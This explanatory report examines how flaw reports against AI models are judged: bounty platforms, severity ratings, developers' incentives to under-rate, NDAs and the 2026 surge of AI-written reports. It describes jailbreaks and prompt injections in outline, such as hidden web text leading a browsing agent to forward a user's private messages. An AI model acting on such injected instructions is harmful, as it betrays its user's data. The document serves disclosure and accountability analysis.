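# Who judges flaw reports against AI models: developers, platforms or independent adjudicators

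## How a flaw report is judged at AI companies

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for reports of flaws in its products, on terms it sets in advance. Makers of ordinary software (vendors) have long run such programmes, often through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The platform hosts the programme for a paying client, receives the reports and in many cases does the first review (triage) to decide whether a report is reproducible, in scope and worth passing on. Companies that build AI models (developers) have adopted this system largely unchanged. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, and Anthropic runs its programmes on HackerOne.

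AI companies receive reports of ordinary security holes, such as a badly configured server, but also of newer kinds of flaws that come from the model itself. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so across a wide range of harmful requests. A prompt injection makes a model act against its user's wishes through instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email.

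At AI companies, the developer of a model nearly always judges the flaw reports about it. People disagree about whether this is a good arrangement, and much of the disagreement is about procedure.

### One report, three decisions

Suppose a reporter (the outside person or team that submits a flaw) finds that hidden text on a web page can make OpenAI's browsing agent forward a user's private messages to a stranger. This falls under the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened on 25 March for abuse and safety risks that may not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. The reporter files the report on Bugcrowd, with steps to reproduce the attack.

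The first decision is whether the report is valid, meaning that it shows a real flaw covered by the programme's rules. Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards* defines a valid bug as one that is in scope under the programme's brief and that either the triage engineer or the client can reproduce. To earn cash, the reporter must also be the first to report it. A Bugcrowd engineer usually checks the report and marks it "Triaged", and the client then moves it to "Unresolved", which means accepted and awaiting a fix. OpenAI's own safety and security teams triage reports to its Safety Bug Bounty, and may pass a report to the company's separate security bounty if it belongs there.

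Severity is how much harm a flaw could do. Bugcrowd expresses it as a priority from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational). The starting value comes from the platform's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a public list of common flaws with a baseline rating for each. Clients have had some influence on those baselines, because Bugcrowd says it set them using factors that include each kind of flaw's average acceptance rate and the exclusions clients commonly request. Flaws in language models entered the taxonomy only in December 2023 (Bugcrowd, 2023).

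The client then sets the reward with Bugcrowd's input, typically based on the market rate for flaws of that priority and this one's impact on the client's business.

A reporter who wins one of these decisions can still lose the next. OpenAI might accept that the hijack is real but rate it P4 because the victim must first do something unusual. Or it might rate the hijack P1 and pay nothing because somebody else reported it an hour earlier. A complaint that a company "rejected" a finding could concern any of the three decisions, and each takes different evidence to settle. For example, rerunning the attack can show that the flaw exists, but not that it is worth $5,000.

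On both platforms the client makes the final decision, even when the platform reviews the report first. In HackerOne's *Report States*, a guide to report labels, a report moves to "Pending Program Review" once the platform's triage staff validate it, and its severity and final state remain open until the client's team has reviewed it. GitLab, a software vendor, tells its engineers in its *HackerOne Process* to "trust but verify" the platform's validation, then decide for themselves whether the report is in scope and calculate its severity score on CVSS, the 0 to 10 scale for software vulnerabilities. Google does its own triage. An engineer accepts a report and files a bug, and a panel then votes, usually within two or three weeks. According to Google, the panel may still find the report out of scope, a duplicate, or a description of the product working as intended.

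### What the closing label does to pay and standing

The state in which a report is closed affects both the fee and the reporter's running score, which platforms use to decide access to later work. On HackerOne, a new reporter starts with 100 points, and the score cannot fall below zero. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a high score can lead to invitations to private programmes, and a falling score limits how many reports the person may submit over a set period.

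| HackerOne state | Meaning | Pay | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The client has fixed the flaw | Eligible for a bounty | +7, and a further 10 to 50 if a bounty follows |
| Duplicate | Someone reported it earlier, or the client already knew | As a rule none | +2, 0 or −5, depending on how the original closed and whether it was already public |
| Informative | The information is correct but requires no action | None | 0 |
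| Not applicable | No reproducible issue, or no security consequence shown | None | −5 |
| Spam | No legitimate vulnerability, or an abusive report | None | −10 |

The extra points for a bounty depend on its size relative to the programme's average. A payment at least one standard deviation above the mean earns 50 points, and one more than a standard deviation below it earns 10. A programme's first ten bounties count at the lowest rate, until there is an average to compare with. Because severity affects the size of the bounty, a severity rating can change a reporter's standing several times more than the report's validity alone.

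A reporter who sees only that HackerOne lists her report as informative cannot tell whether the company considers it out of scope or agrees that the flaw exists. HackerOne notes that clients use this state for out-of-scope submissions, for issues they have already listed as known, and often for accepted risk, meaning that the client agrees the flaw is there and has chosen to live with it. HackerOne also closes a report as informative automatically if a request for more information goes unanswered for 30 days. The closure itself deducts no points, but a reporter can still lose the 7 points she received when the client marked the report as triaged, because HackerOne takes them back if the report closes in any state other than resolved.

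Bugcrowd ties standing to priority more directly. The wording below follows Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority*, and the points are those in its guide to rewards.

| Priority | Typical flaw | Points | Points for a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, critical | Full administrator access, remote code execution, financial theft | 40 | 10 |
| P2, high | Affects the software's security and the processes it supports | 20 | 5 |
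| P3, medium | Affects several users with little or no action on their part | 10 | 0 |
| P4, low | Affects single users and needs interaction or major preconditions | 5 | 0 |
| P5, informational | Cannot be exploited, is there by design, or is an acceptable business risk | 0 | 0 |

Bugcrowd's *Opt-In Program* explains that P5 findings move to the status "Informational" by default, and clients who want to fix some of them must ask. OpenAI's security bounty awards no money or points for P5 findings. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* still counts "Informational" as an accepted outcome, for findings that the client can reproduce but will not fix, while "Out of Scope" and "Not Reproducible" are rejections. These statuses affect a researcher's accuracy, which Bugcrowd's *How We Measure Researcher Performance* defines as valid submissions divided by the total of valid and invalid ones.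 Informational findings count as valid, out-of-scope findings count as invalid, and "Not Applicable" findings are left out of the calculation.

To qualify for private invitations, a reporter needs a short record on the platform, accuracy above 50% over the past 90 days, and at least one valid P1 to P3 finding in the same period. A reporter with six valid reports and five invalid ones has an accuracy of 55%, and one more out-of-scope ruling would lower it to exactly 50% and disqualify her. Downgrading a finding from P3 to P4 halves its points and means it no longer counts toward the P1 to P3 requirement.

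### How an AI flaw differs from a software vulnerability

These states and levels suit software vulnerabilities, which usually have a location in the code, a demonstration that works each time and a patch that fixes them. A prompt injection that steals data comes fairly close to this pattern. Under its published severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates an injection that extracts another user's data as Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and as Important if the victim must click at least once. Microsoft gives no severity rating to harmful content, such as weapons advice or hate speech, and decides only whether a case is in scope for investigation.

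Flaw reports are hard to judge partly because a model's output varies between runs. The same prompt can succeed once and fail an hour later with no change to the product, so an engineer has to measure how often the flaw can be reproduced. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires prompt injection behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, but OpenAI announced that threshold without specifying a number of attempts. If an engineer tries an attack five times and passes it on three or more successes, an attack with a true success rate of 60% will fail the test about 32% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% will pass equally often. With fifty attempts and a pass mark of 25, the attack that works 60% of the time will fail only about 6% of the time. Two engineers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same report simply because they ran different numbers of attempts.

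The developer also decides, in its own policy, what counts as a failure. Software vendors argue about intended behaviour too, as Google's panel shows, but a model has no specification apart from what its developer has decided it should refuse. In the post that set out the cyber safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories: prohibited use (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Its classifiers, the filters that accompany the model, are meant to block the first two, but they also deliberately block a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin. A reporter who gets a low-risk request past the filter has therefore bypassed a safeguard, but only to obtain something Anthropic has little objection to releasing. Anthropic does not count tricks that make the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing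 instructions to it, as failures, and Microsoft takes the same view of its own products. In agent products, whether a behaviour counts as a flaw can depend on the settings. Under its security bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic holds the user responsible for some effects of letting its coding tool, Claude Code, accept edits automatically.

Harm is the hardest part to judge, because it depends on what the answer adds to what people can already find. A jailbreak that produces a recipe does damage only to the extent that the recipe was hard to get, whereas a flaw that exposes a stranger's mailbox does the same damage whether or not anyone else knows of it. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging library that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell at that time, assuming no other tool could, would rank as severe.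 The same model behaviour today would score zero on Anthropic's draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The developers agree on this principle but use different baselines. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information "easily findable via search engines". Microsoft includes content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons only if it contains information not readily available to the public. For cyber flaws, Anthropic compares the output with existing tools and with what other widely available models can do. The ratings depend partly on expert judgments that can't be made from the transcript alone, such as a biologist's view of how hard a protocol is to find or a security engineer's view of what a rival model would have produced.

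Some developers also say that model flaws cannot be fixed the way bugs can. OpenAI's security bounty brief describes them as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sends reporters to a feedback form. Google has taken a similar position on jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They point to methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, the developers' argument supports allowing more time for repairs but does little to justify excluding jailbreaks from bounties altogether.

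### The main programmes in late 2026

Developers have dealt with these difficulties mostly by sending security flaws to public bounties that exclude jailbreaks, and the most dangerous jailbreaks to private programmes with a fixed test. OpenAI's private programme concerns biological weapons. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first participant to find one prompt that made the model answer all five of a set of biosafety questions from a clean chat, without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the round into an ongoing programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions, but pays on a sliding scale according to how detailed and accurate the extracted answers are. A fixed test removes much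 of the argument over validity, because it is clear whether the model answered the questions. Partial success is still open to dispute, and both companies judge it at their own discretion.

Anthropic opened its third channel in July 2026, after the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. Anyone may submit a cyber jailbreak of that model, but Anthropic does not pay for submissions.

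Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have no comparable programme. The entries for them below cover only jailbreaks and give what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026. Any disclosure programmes these companies have are only for conventional security flaws.

| Programme | Who judges | Public rubric? | Jailbreaks in scope? | Top reward | Non-disclosure terms | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
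| OpenAI security bounty (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI, starting from Bugcrowd's rating | Yes, as a starting point | No | $100,000 | Secret until OpenAI authorises release; it aims to do so within 90 days | Explanation of any downgrade; Bugcrowd support ticket |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's safety and security teams | In part: scope rules and the 50% threshold | No | $7,500 | As for the security bounty | Bugcrowd support ticket |
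| OpenAI Bio Bounty (private) | OpenAI | Form of the test only | Yes, universal ones on biology | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | None announced |
| Anthropic security bounty (HackerOne) | Anthropic, at its sole discretion | List of exclusions, no severity scale | No | No maximum in the policy | Secret until Anthropic confirms in writing; reporters may alert other companies to similar flaws | None in the policy |
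| Anthropic model safety bounty (HackerOne, by application) | Anthropic | No, internal rubric | Yes, universal ones on biology | $35,000 | NDA, covering even resolved jailbreaks | None in the terms |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme (HackerOne) | Anthropic | Yes, a draft scale | Yes, cyber only, Fable 5 | Unpaid | No NDA; reporter agrees timing with Anthropic and may tell other developers | None announced |
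| Google | No jailbreak programme; feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | None for jailbreaks | No | None for jailbreaks | No jailbreak programme | None for jailbreaks |
| Meta | No jailbreak programme | None for jailbreaks | No | None for jailbreaks | No jailbreak programme | None for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | No jailbreak programme; a safety mailbox takes model issues | None for jailbreaks | No | None for jailbreaks | No jailbreak programme | None for jailbreaks |

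The top rewards are a poor guide to what a typical report earns. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $100,000, but that Bugcrowd showed 417 rewarded bugs and an average payout of about $591 over the previous three months. The new safety bounty had rewarded two reports in its first days, at an average of $500. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI decides the amounts, and the safety bounty's $7,500 maximum is for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues that come with clear recommendations for a fix.

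Reports that no programme covers tend not to be judged at all. Anthropic's security policy gives an email address for jailbreaks outside its scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's thumbs-down button and found that it gave no acknowledgement and no room to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address with a universal jailbreak and screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

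Reporters who do get a ruling have few ways to contest it. On Bugcrowd, a reporter who disagrees with the final status must first try to settle it with the client. The reporter can then open a support ticket with the platform, which may mediate, but the client still decides the status. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published terms offer review by anyone outside the company. Non-disclosure terms further limit the options for the best-paid reports. A participant in Anthropic's model safety bounty who thinks the company has rated a jailbreak too low may not show it to an outside biologist for a second opinion without Anthropic's permission.

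## The case against developers grading reports on their own models

When a developer grades a jailbreak of its own model, it is also grading its own safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives the company a standing reason to understate how serious a report is, because developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. They think this reason grows stronger as the public worries more about misuse.

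The concern predates jailbreak bounties. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that developers pilot bounties for safety flaws, but noted that, by default, organisations that develop AI have an incentive to report mainly their successes. It also warned that a bounty with private submissions gives outsiders little assurance unless the company has explicit policies for handling reports.

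Hidden rubrics make it hard to check whether a developer's incentives have affected its ratings. Outsiders who doubt a vendor's CVSS score can score the flaw themselves using the published criteria, but a reporter who doubts the rating of a biology jailbreak can't do this because Anthropic keeps that rubric internal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that rubrics differ so much between companies that a top-severity flaw at one might be considered minor at another. Anthropic conceded part of this in July 2026, when it wrote that the field had no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

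Both critics know the process at first hand, Barton-Cooper from submitting reports and Gleave through the tests that FAR.AI runs before release for developers including OpenAI. They say that even an established organisation finds that developers listen but dispute severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. However, both critics submit reports and would benefit from higher ratings, and they don't say how often a developer's rating was too low.

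### Fear of creating a record

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason to leave reports unanswered. They rely on van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who warned in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that companies might avoid investigating or documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

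In US law, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write a computer worm, and the owners of the damaged machines sue the developer. Courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. If the developer had already rated a report of that jailbreak "critical", it would find it very hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. If it had closed the same report as "informative", it could at least argue that its engineers saw no serious danger.

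The idea has a longer history in the law on toxic products. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts had made it rational for manufacturers not to test for long-term harm. Victims had to produce research linking a product to their illness, and usually only the manufacturer could do that research. A firm could generally expect to escape liability if it did none, whereas testing that found a hazard would give plaintiffs evidence against it. Some courts accepted thorough, state-of-the-art testing as a complete defence, but plaintiffs could often choose a court that didn't. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed the liability rules.

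The analogy with AI is imperfect. A chemical company can remain ignorant by not running an experiment, whereas a jailbreak report contains the results of an experiment already done, and the reporter keeps a copy. The developer can still offer no channel for such reports, leave them unanswered or rate them low. Each choice carries legal risk, since a jury may think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that received it and acted.

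*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting how a company manages risk can make its models safer and cut its costs, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable practice. But the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights notes that plaintiffs may cite a firm's internal AI policies and public statements as the standard it should have met. A published severity rubric could help a plaintiff in the same way, which gives a developer a legal motive to keep its rubric private.

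It is unclear how much these fears matter in practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues raised the problem as a possibility, while discussing how legislators might prevent it, and gave no example of a developer doing it. Victims may also never discover that an AI system played a part in their loss. Courts have yet to settle what AI developers owe the people their products harm. Of the two leading chatbot cases in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, one settled before the court reached the merits, and in the other the court has not yet ruled on duty, defect or causation.

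The best evidence that developers care about liability is political. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, though the company later retreated. The testimony shows that OpenAI wanted less liability, as most companies do, but not that anyone there marked down a report for that reason.

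Legislators could remove the motive. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, treating those records as evidence of care, or making developers liable for certain harms even if they were careful. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, also calls for liability rules that oblige companies to investigate what they have chosen not to know.

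### When under-rating pays

These motives can be put into a single inequality. A developer that rates a report below its true severity gains in two ways. It saves some or all of the reward, *S*, and it avoids the reputational, legal and regulatory costs, *A*, that an honest rating would bring. Against this stands the chance, *p*, that outsiders learn of the under-rating, multiplied by what that exposure would cost the company, *C*. A developer that cares only about its own costs will under-rate when

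*S* + *A* > *p* × *C*

The break-even chance of exposure is therefore (*S* + *A*) / *C*. Below it, under-rating pays.

Take a universal biology jailbreak that deserves the top reward of $50,000 in OpenAI's private programme, and suppose that the company considers rejecting it outright. Every other figure here is invented for illustration:

- **Reward saved:** $50,000.
- **Reputational cost avoided:** $2 million in lost sales.
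- **Legal cost avoided:** $1 million, from a one in 1,000 chance that the record decides a $1 billion lawsuit.
- **Regulatory cost avoided:** $1 million, from a 2% chance that a regulator reacts to the rating by restricting a product, at a cost of $50 million.
- **Cost of exposure:** $40 million, if the press, customers and governments learn that the company buried the finding.

The company gains $4.05 million by under-rating and loses $40 million if it is exposed, so it breaks even when the chance of exposure is 4.05 / 40, or about 10%. If it thinks the chance is 20%, its expected loss is $8 million and it does better to rate honestly, but at 5% the expected loss falls to $2 million and under-rating pays.

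Removing the reward barely changes this result, moving the break-even point from 10.1% to 10.0%. If the reward were the only thing at stake, under-rating would save money on average only when the chance of exposure was below about one in 800. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $50,000 in less than three minutes. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a maximum for ordinary security flaws more than three times the biology reward, which also suggests that OpenAI is not trying hard to save sums of this size. The argument that developers under-rate reports to save on bounties is therefore weak. The critics' case depends on the other costs, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

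The regulatory cost is the most likely to be far larger than in the example, as the reported suspension of Fable 5 suggests. A 10% chance of a restriction costing $500 million would make the expected regulatory cost $50 million. That alone is more than the whole cost of exposure assumed above, so under-rating would save the company money even if it were certain to be caught. In practice, the company would also expect exposure to cost more, because it would have misled the regulator too.

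The inequality includes only the developer's own losses. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, a company can't pay damages beyond its resources, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent harms larger than that. Accurate ratings matter most for reports of flaws like a jailbreak that could contribute to mass casualties, where the harm to the public could be many times larger than any loss in the company's calculation.

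### How non-disclosure terms lower the chance of exposure

Self-grading relies on developers fearing for their reputation if they are caught rating reports unfairly. They will be caught only if the reporter makes the dispute public and outsiders then agree that the rating was too low. Non-disclosure agreements make reporters less likely to go public, and hidden rubrics make outsiders less likely to agree with them.

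The table continues the invented example, in which under-rating gains the company $4.05 million and exposure costs $40 million.

| Terms | Reporter goes public | Outsiders agree the rating was too low | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No NDA, published rubric | 50% | 40% | 20% | $8 million |
| NDA, published rubric | 10% | 40% | 4% | $1.6 million |
| No NDA, hidden rubric | 50% | 10% | 5% | $2 million |
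| NDA, hidden rubric | 10% | 10% | 1% | $0.4 million |

With these figures, honesty costs less only under the first set of terms. Either the NDA or the hidden rubric alone reverses the result, and the private biology programmes have both.

OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its GPT-5.5 biology programme covers communications as well as prompts and findings, so a participant may not publish the company's explanation of why it rejected her report. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants may say they belong to the programme but may not name other participants or reveal the test questions. Two people who received different ratings for similar work would therefore struggle to find each other, and an outside expert could not look up what the model was asked.

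Reporters who refuse to sign do not restore the check on the developer's grading. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many publish their jailbreaks on X instead. The public then learns that the model has a flaw, but nothing about how the developer grades reports, because the developer never graded these.

NDAs have a legitimate purpose. A biology jailbreak published before the fix could help someone build a weapon, and a technique that one developer has blocked may still work on another's model. But Anthropic's NDA also covers jailbreaks it has already resolved, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether either company's terms allow a participant to warn other affected developers. In older software practice, the reporter gave the vendor a few months to fix a flaw and could then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs permanently,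 but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They would also have developers publish how often managers overrule an independent expert's rating, so that systematic under-grading hurts the company's reputation.

The critics do not discuss the fact that an NDA also hides an honest rating. If OpenAI accepts a universal jailbreak, pays the $50,000 and fixes the flaw, the public may never hear of it, so an honest rating does little harm to the company's reputation. In the example, cutting the avoided reputational cost from $2 million to $200,000 reduces the gain from under-rating to $2.25 million, which still exceeds the $400,000 expected cost of exposure under an NDA and a hidden rubric. If the legal and regulatory costs were also a tenth of the assumed size, the gain would fall to $450,000, only slightly more than the expected cost. Secrecy therefore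 weakens the motive to under-rate as well as the check on it, and the case against self-grading under an NDA rests mainly on the legal and regulatory costs. The reputational motive returns if the company wants to announce that nobody has broken its safeguards, because an honest rating would contradict that claim.

Anthropic's cyber programme, which has no NDA and uses a draft public scale, comes closest to the first row of the table. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare it with Anthropic's biology programme and infer that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, determines how open a company is. The timing fits their explanation, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government intervened. But Anthropic could also reasonably think that biological details are more dangerous to release, and two programmes at one company are too little evidence to tell which explanation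 is right.

### Bad faith, motivated reasoning and scope

Critics of self-grading sometimes run together accusations that need quite different proof.

Bad faith means that someone at the company knows what a report deserves and gives it less. Outside experts who disagree with a rating can't establish this, because an honest mistake would look the same to them. Proof would have to come from a whistleblower or from documents that a court orders the company to hand over, such as an internal message rating the flaw critical on the day the company told the reporter it was minor. A company that closed a report as informative and then rushed out a fix would also need to explain why. Barton-Cooper and Gleave present no evidence of this kind and accuse no named company of lying.

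Low payouts are poor evidence of bad faith. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports and that the recent average payout was $250, the programme's minimum. The post gives the robustness of most of OpenAI's systems as the likeliest explanation, but does not rule out that too few people knew of the programme or that OpenAI was narrowing what counted in order to spend less. OpenAI publishes no record of which reports it accepts and rejects, and the post recommends publishing real examples of both, with reasons.

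Motivated reasoning can lead even an honest engineer who would prefer a report to be wrong to check it harder when the attack succeeds than when it fails. The attack described earlier works 60% of the time but fails a five-attempt test about 32% of the time. If the engineer repeats the test once after a pass but never after a failure, the attack has to pass twice and is rejected about 53% of the time, though the engineer could defend each step as careful.

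Independent experts could test for this bias by rating a sample of past reports again, on the same rubric and without seeing the developer's ratings. Some disagreement is inevitable, so the sign of bias would be that the developer's ratings are usually the lower ones. If the experts and the developer disagreed on 30 reports, and honest differences were equally likely to go either way, the developer would be lower on about 15. The chance of its being lower on 25 or more would be around one in 6,000. Even that result could mean that the experts rate too high. A second test would remove the model's name from a set of transcripts and have several developers rate them all. If a developer rated its own model's failures lower than its rivals did, but agreed with them about other models' failures, the experts' leanings could not explain the difference. Both tests require access to reports that the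 NDAs now keep private.

Scope rules can force even a fair grader to reject a harmful finding before anyone considers how harmful it is. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found 48 that mentioned AI flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. Of the ten mentions of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model, nine put it in scope. Piao and colleagues think companies accept extraction reports so consistently because their own intellectual property is at risk.

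These figures show that companies commonly exclude jailbreaks, but it is less clear why. The most common stated reasons were that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight companies) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Google argued in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This makes sense if a flaw means harm to another user's account, but it leaves out people who might be injured by a weapon made with the model's help. The numbers are also small, and the policies date from no later than August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty. Over the years that Piao and colleagues tracked, companies changed their rules on what was eligible about twice as often as their rules on exclusions, and many of the recent changes added AI flaws, so companies don't appear to be steadily narrowing what they accept.

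A critic who calls scope rules self-serving would need evidence that companies exclude flaws because acknowledging them would damage the company, rather than because the flaws are hard to reproduce or fix. A company that excluded a type of flaw from its bounty while its own engineers routinely fixed it would help make that case. Showing that the rules do harm only requires finding serious reports that no programme would judge. Barton-Cooper's chemical weapons jailbreak is an example if, as he says, it drew only an automated reply from SpaceXAI. Such reports also never enter a company's statistics, so a developer that excludes jailbreaks can truthfully announce that it has received no valid report of a critical one.

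## The case for leaving the judgment with the developer

The main reasons to let a developer judge flaw reports are that it knows things about its model that outsiders can't, and that it has to fix any flaws a judge confirms. These reasons apply even to a company that doesn't want to hide bad news.

### What only the developer can see

Suppose a reporter says a prompt gets past a model's cyber filter one time in five. Anyone with an account can rerun the prompt, but only the developer can search its logs to see which safeguard failed, whether someone has already reported the same weakness, and whether a filter still in testing would stop the attack. If the developer has updated the filter since the report, an outsider will see the attack fail and may conclude the reporter was wrong.

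Software vendors have shown how much this kind of knowledge matters. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that the search and security software company built to triage its HackerOne reports. Some Elastic features fetch data from other servers by design. An outsider can easily mistake this for a vulnerability, but Elastic counts it as one only if the request bypasses a security control or comes from a user who shouldn't be able to make it. Elastic ran the agent on 300 past reports, compared its verdicts with its engineers' verdicts, and added rules to correct the mistakes. Five rounds of this raised the agent's accuracy from 75% to 84%.

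Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, found a similar gap using public HackerOne reports. Without extra context, GPT-5 correctly recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Models did better at spotting invalid reports about information leaks when the researchers gave them a list of reviewers' usual reasons for rejecting such reports.

However, both experiments worked by writing down the reviewers' knowledge, and a company could give the same notes to an outside judge. Elastic also measured accuracy against its own engineers' decisions, so an agent that copied their mistakes would score well.

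Inside knowledge probably matters less for judging how severe a jailbreak is than for finding its cause. To decide whether a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon, a judge needs the answer and a knowledge of biology, and the developer's logs add little. The logs matter more if they show, for example, that a separate monitoring system would have caught the attacker within minutes.

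### Who has to fix the flaw and pay for it

A severity rating affects which flaws engineers fix first. Rice (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, reports that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid, about the same share as before, but companies were fixing only 19% more flaws. If they had been fixing every valid report a year earlier, they would now be leaving about a third unfixed. An outside judge who rated one report too high could delay the fix for a more dangerous flaw that the judge didn't know about.

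Repairing a jailbreak also differs from most software patching because a stricter filter blocks more legitimate requests, and the developer has to answer to the customers who made them.

These are good reasons for the developer to decide what to fix and when, but weaker reasons for it to decide how severe a flaw is. A developer could publish a reward for each severity level, let someone else assign the level, and still choose the order of repairs. It would lose control over individual payments, but the amounts are trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

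### The surge in reports

AI tools have reduced the work of writing a convincing report far more than the work of checking one. Elastic says a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* gives a figure of two or three hours for the software company Splunk, and five or six for a complex case.

The most widely quoted figure comes from Bugcrowd. National Technology News' *Bug bounty programmes strained by ‘never ending’ AI reports* cites the Financial Times as finding that reports to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false. Bugcrowd itself says that its triage queue grew by 334%, almost entirely because of low-quality submissions. A queue can grow much faster than the number of reports arriving. If a team has a backlog of 1,000 reports and clears 1,000 a week,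 a rise in arrivals from 1,000 to about 2,100 a week will increase the backlog by 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd's submissions may therefore have only doubled.

The growth continued after March. HackerOne reported in a November update to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) that July to September was its busiest quarter on record, with 130% more submissions than a year earlier. It said the ratio of good reports to bad was improving, but gave no new figure for the share that were valid. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) reports a 136% rise over the first nine months of the year at Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency software.

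Several programmes stopped paying or stopped taking reports:

- **curl:** This widely used file transfer tool ended its bounty in January. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026), the share of submissions that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had fallen from over 15% to below 5% in 2025.
- **Internet Bug Bounty:** HackerOne suspended submissions to this programme, which had paid out more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012. Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles* (2026) adds that the Node.js project, which relied on it, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.
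- **Google's open-source bounty:** Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. It promised an update in early 2027, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

Report quality has since improved in at least one case. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said the flood of poor reports had eased since March as models got better, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*.

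These figures all concern software and include no jailbreak reports. The private biology programmes also limit how many reports they receive by choosing who may take part. The surge shows that somebody has to filter reports before an expert reads them, but the same person need not make the final decision on the few that reporters dispute. If reporters had appealed 1% of HackerOne's March submissions and each appeal had taken two or three hours, the work would have required six to nine full-time reviewers. That would be manageable unless reporters used AI to write appeals as easily as they write reports.

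Bugcrowd found that some of the accounts behind the surge appeared to belong to security firms that were submitting weak reports to train their AI systems on the platform's decisions. Bugcrowd bans accounts for this. An appeals process that gave detailed reasons would give such firms better training data, and for jailbreaks it might also show attackers what to try next.

### Why reporters don't check their work

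Invalid reports were a problem long before AI could write them. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites figures showing that 34.5% of submissions to Bugcrowd's public programmes were invalid from 2013 to mid-2015, as were 54% of submissions to HackerOne before it began to tighten its rules in 2015. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags built an economic model to explain why so many reports were invalid.

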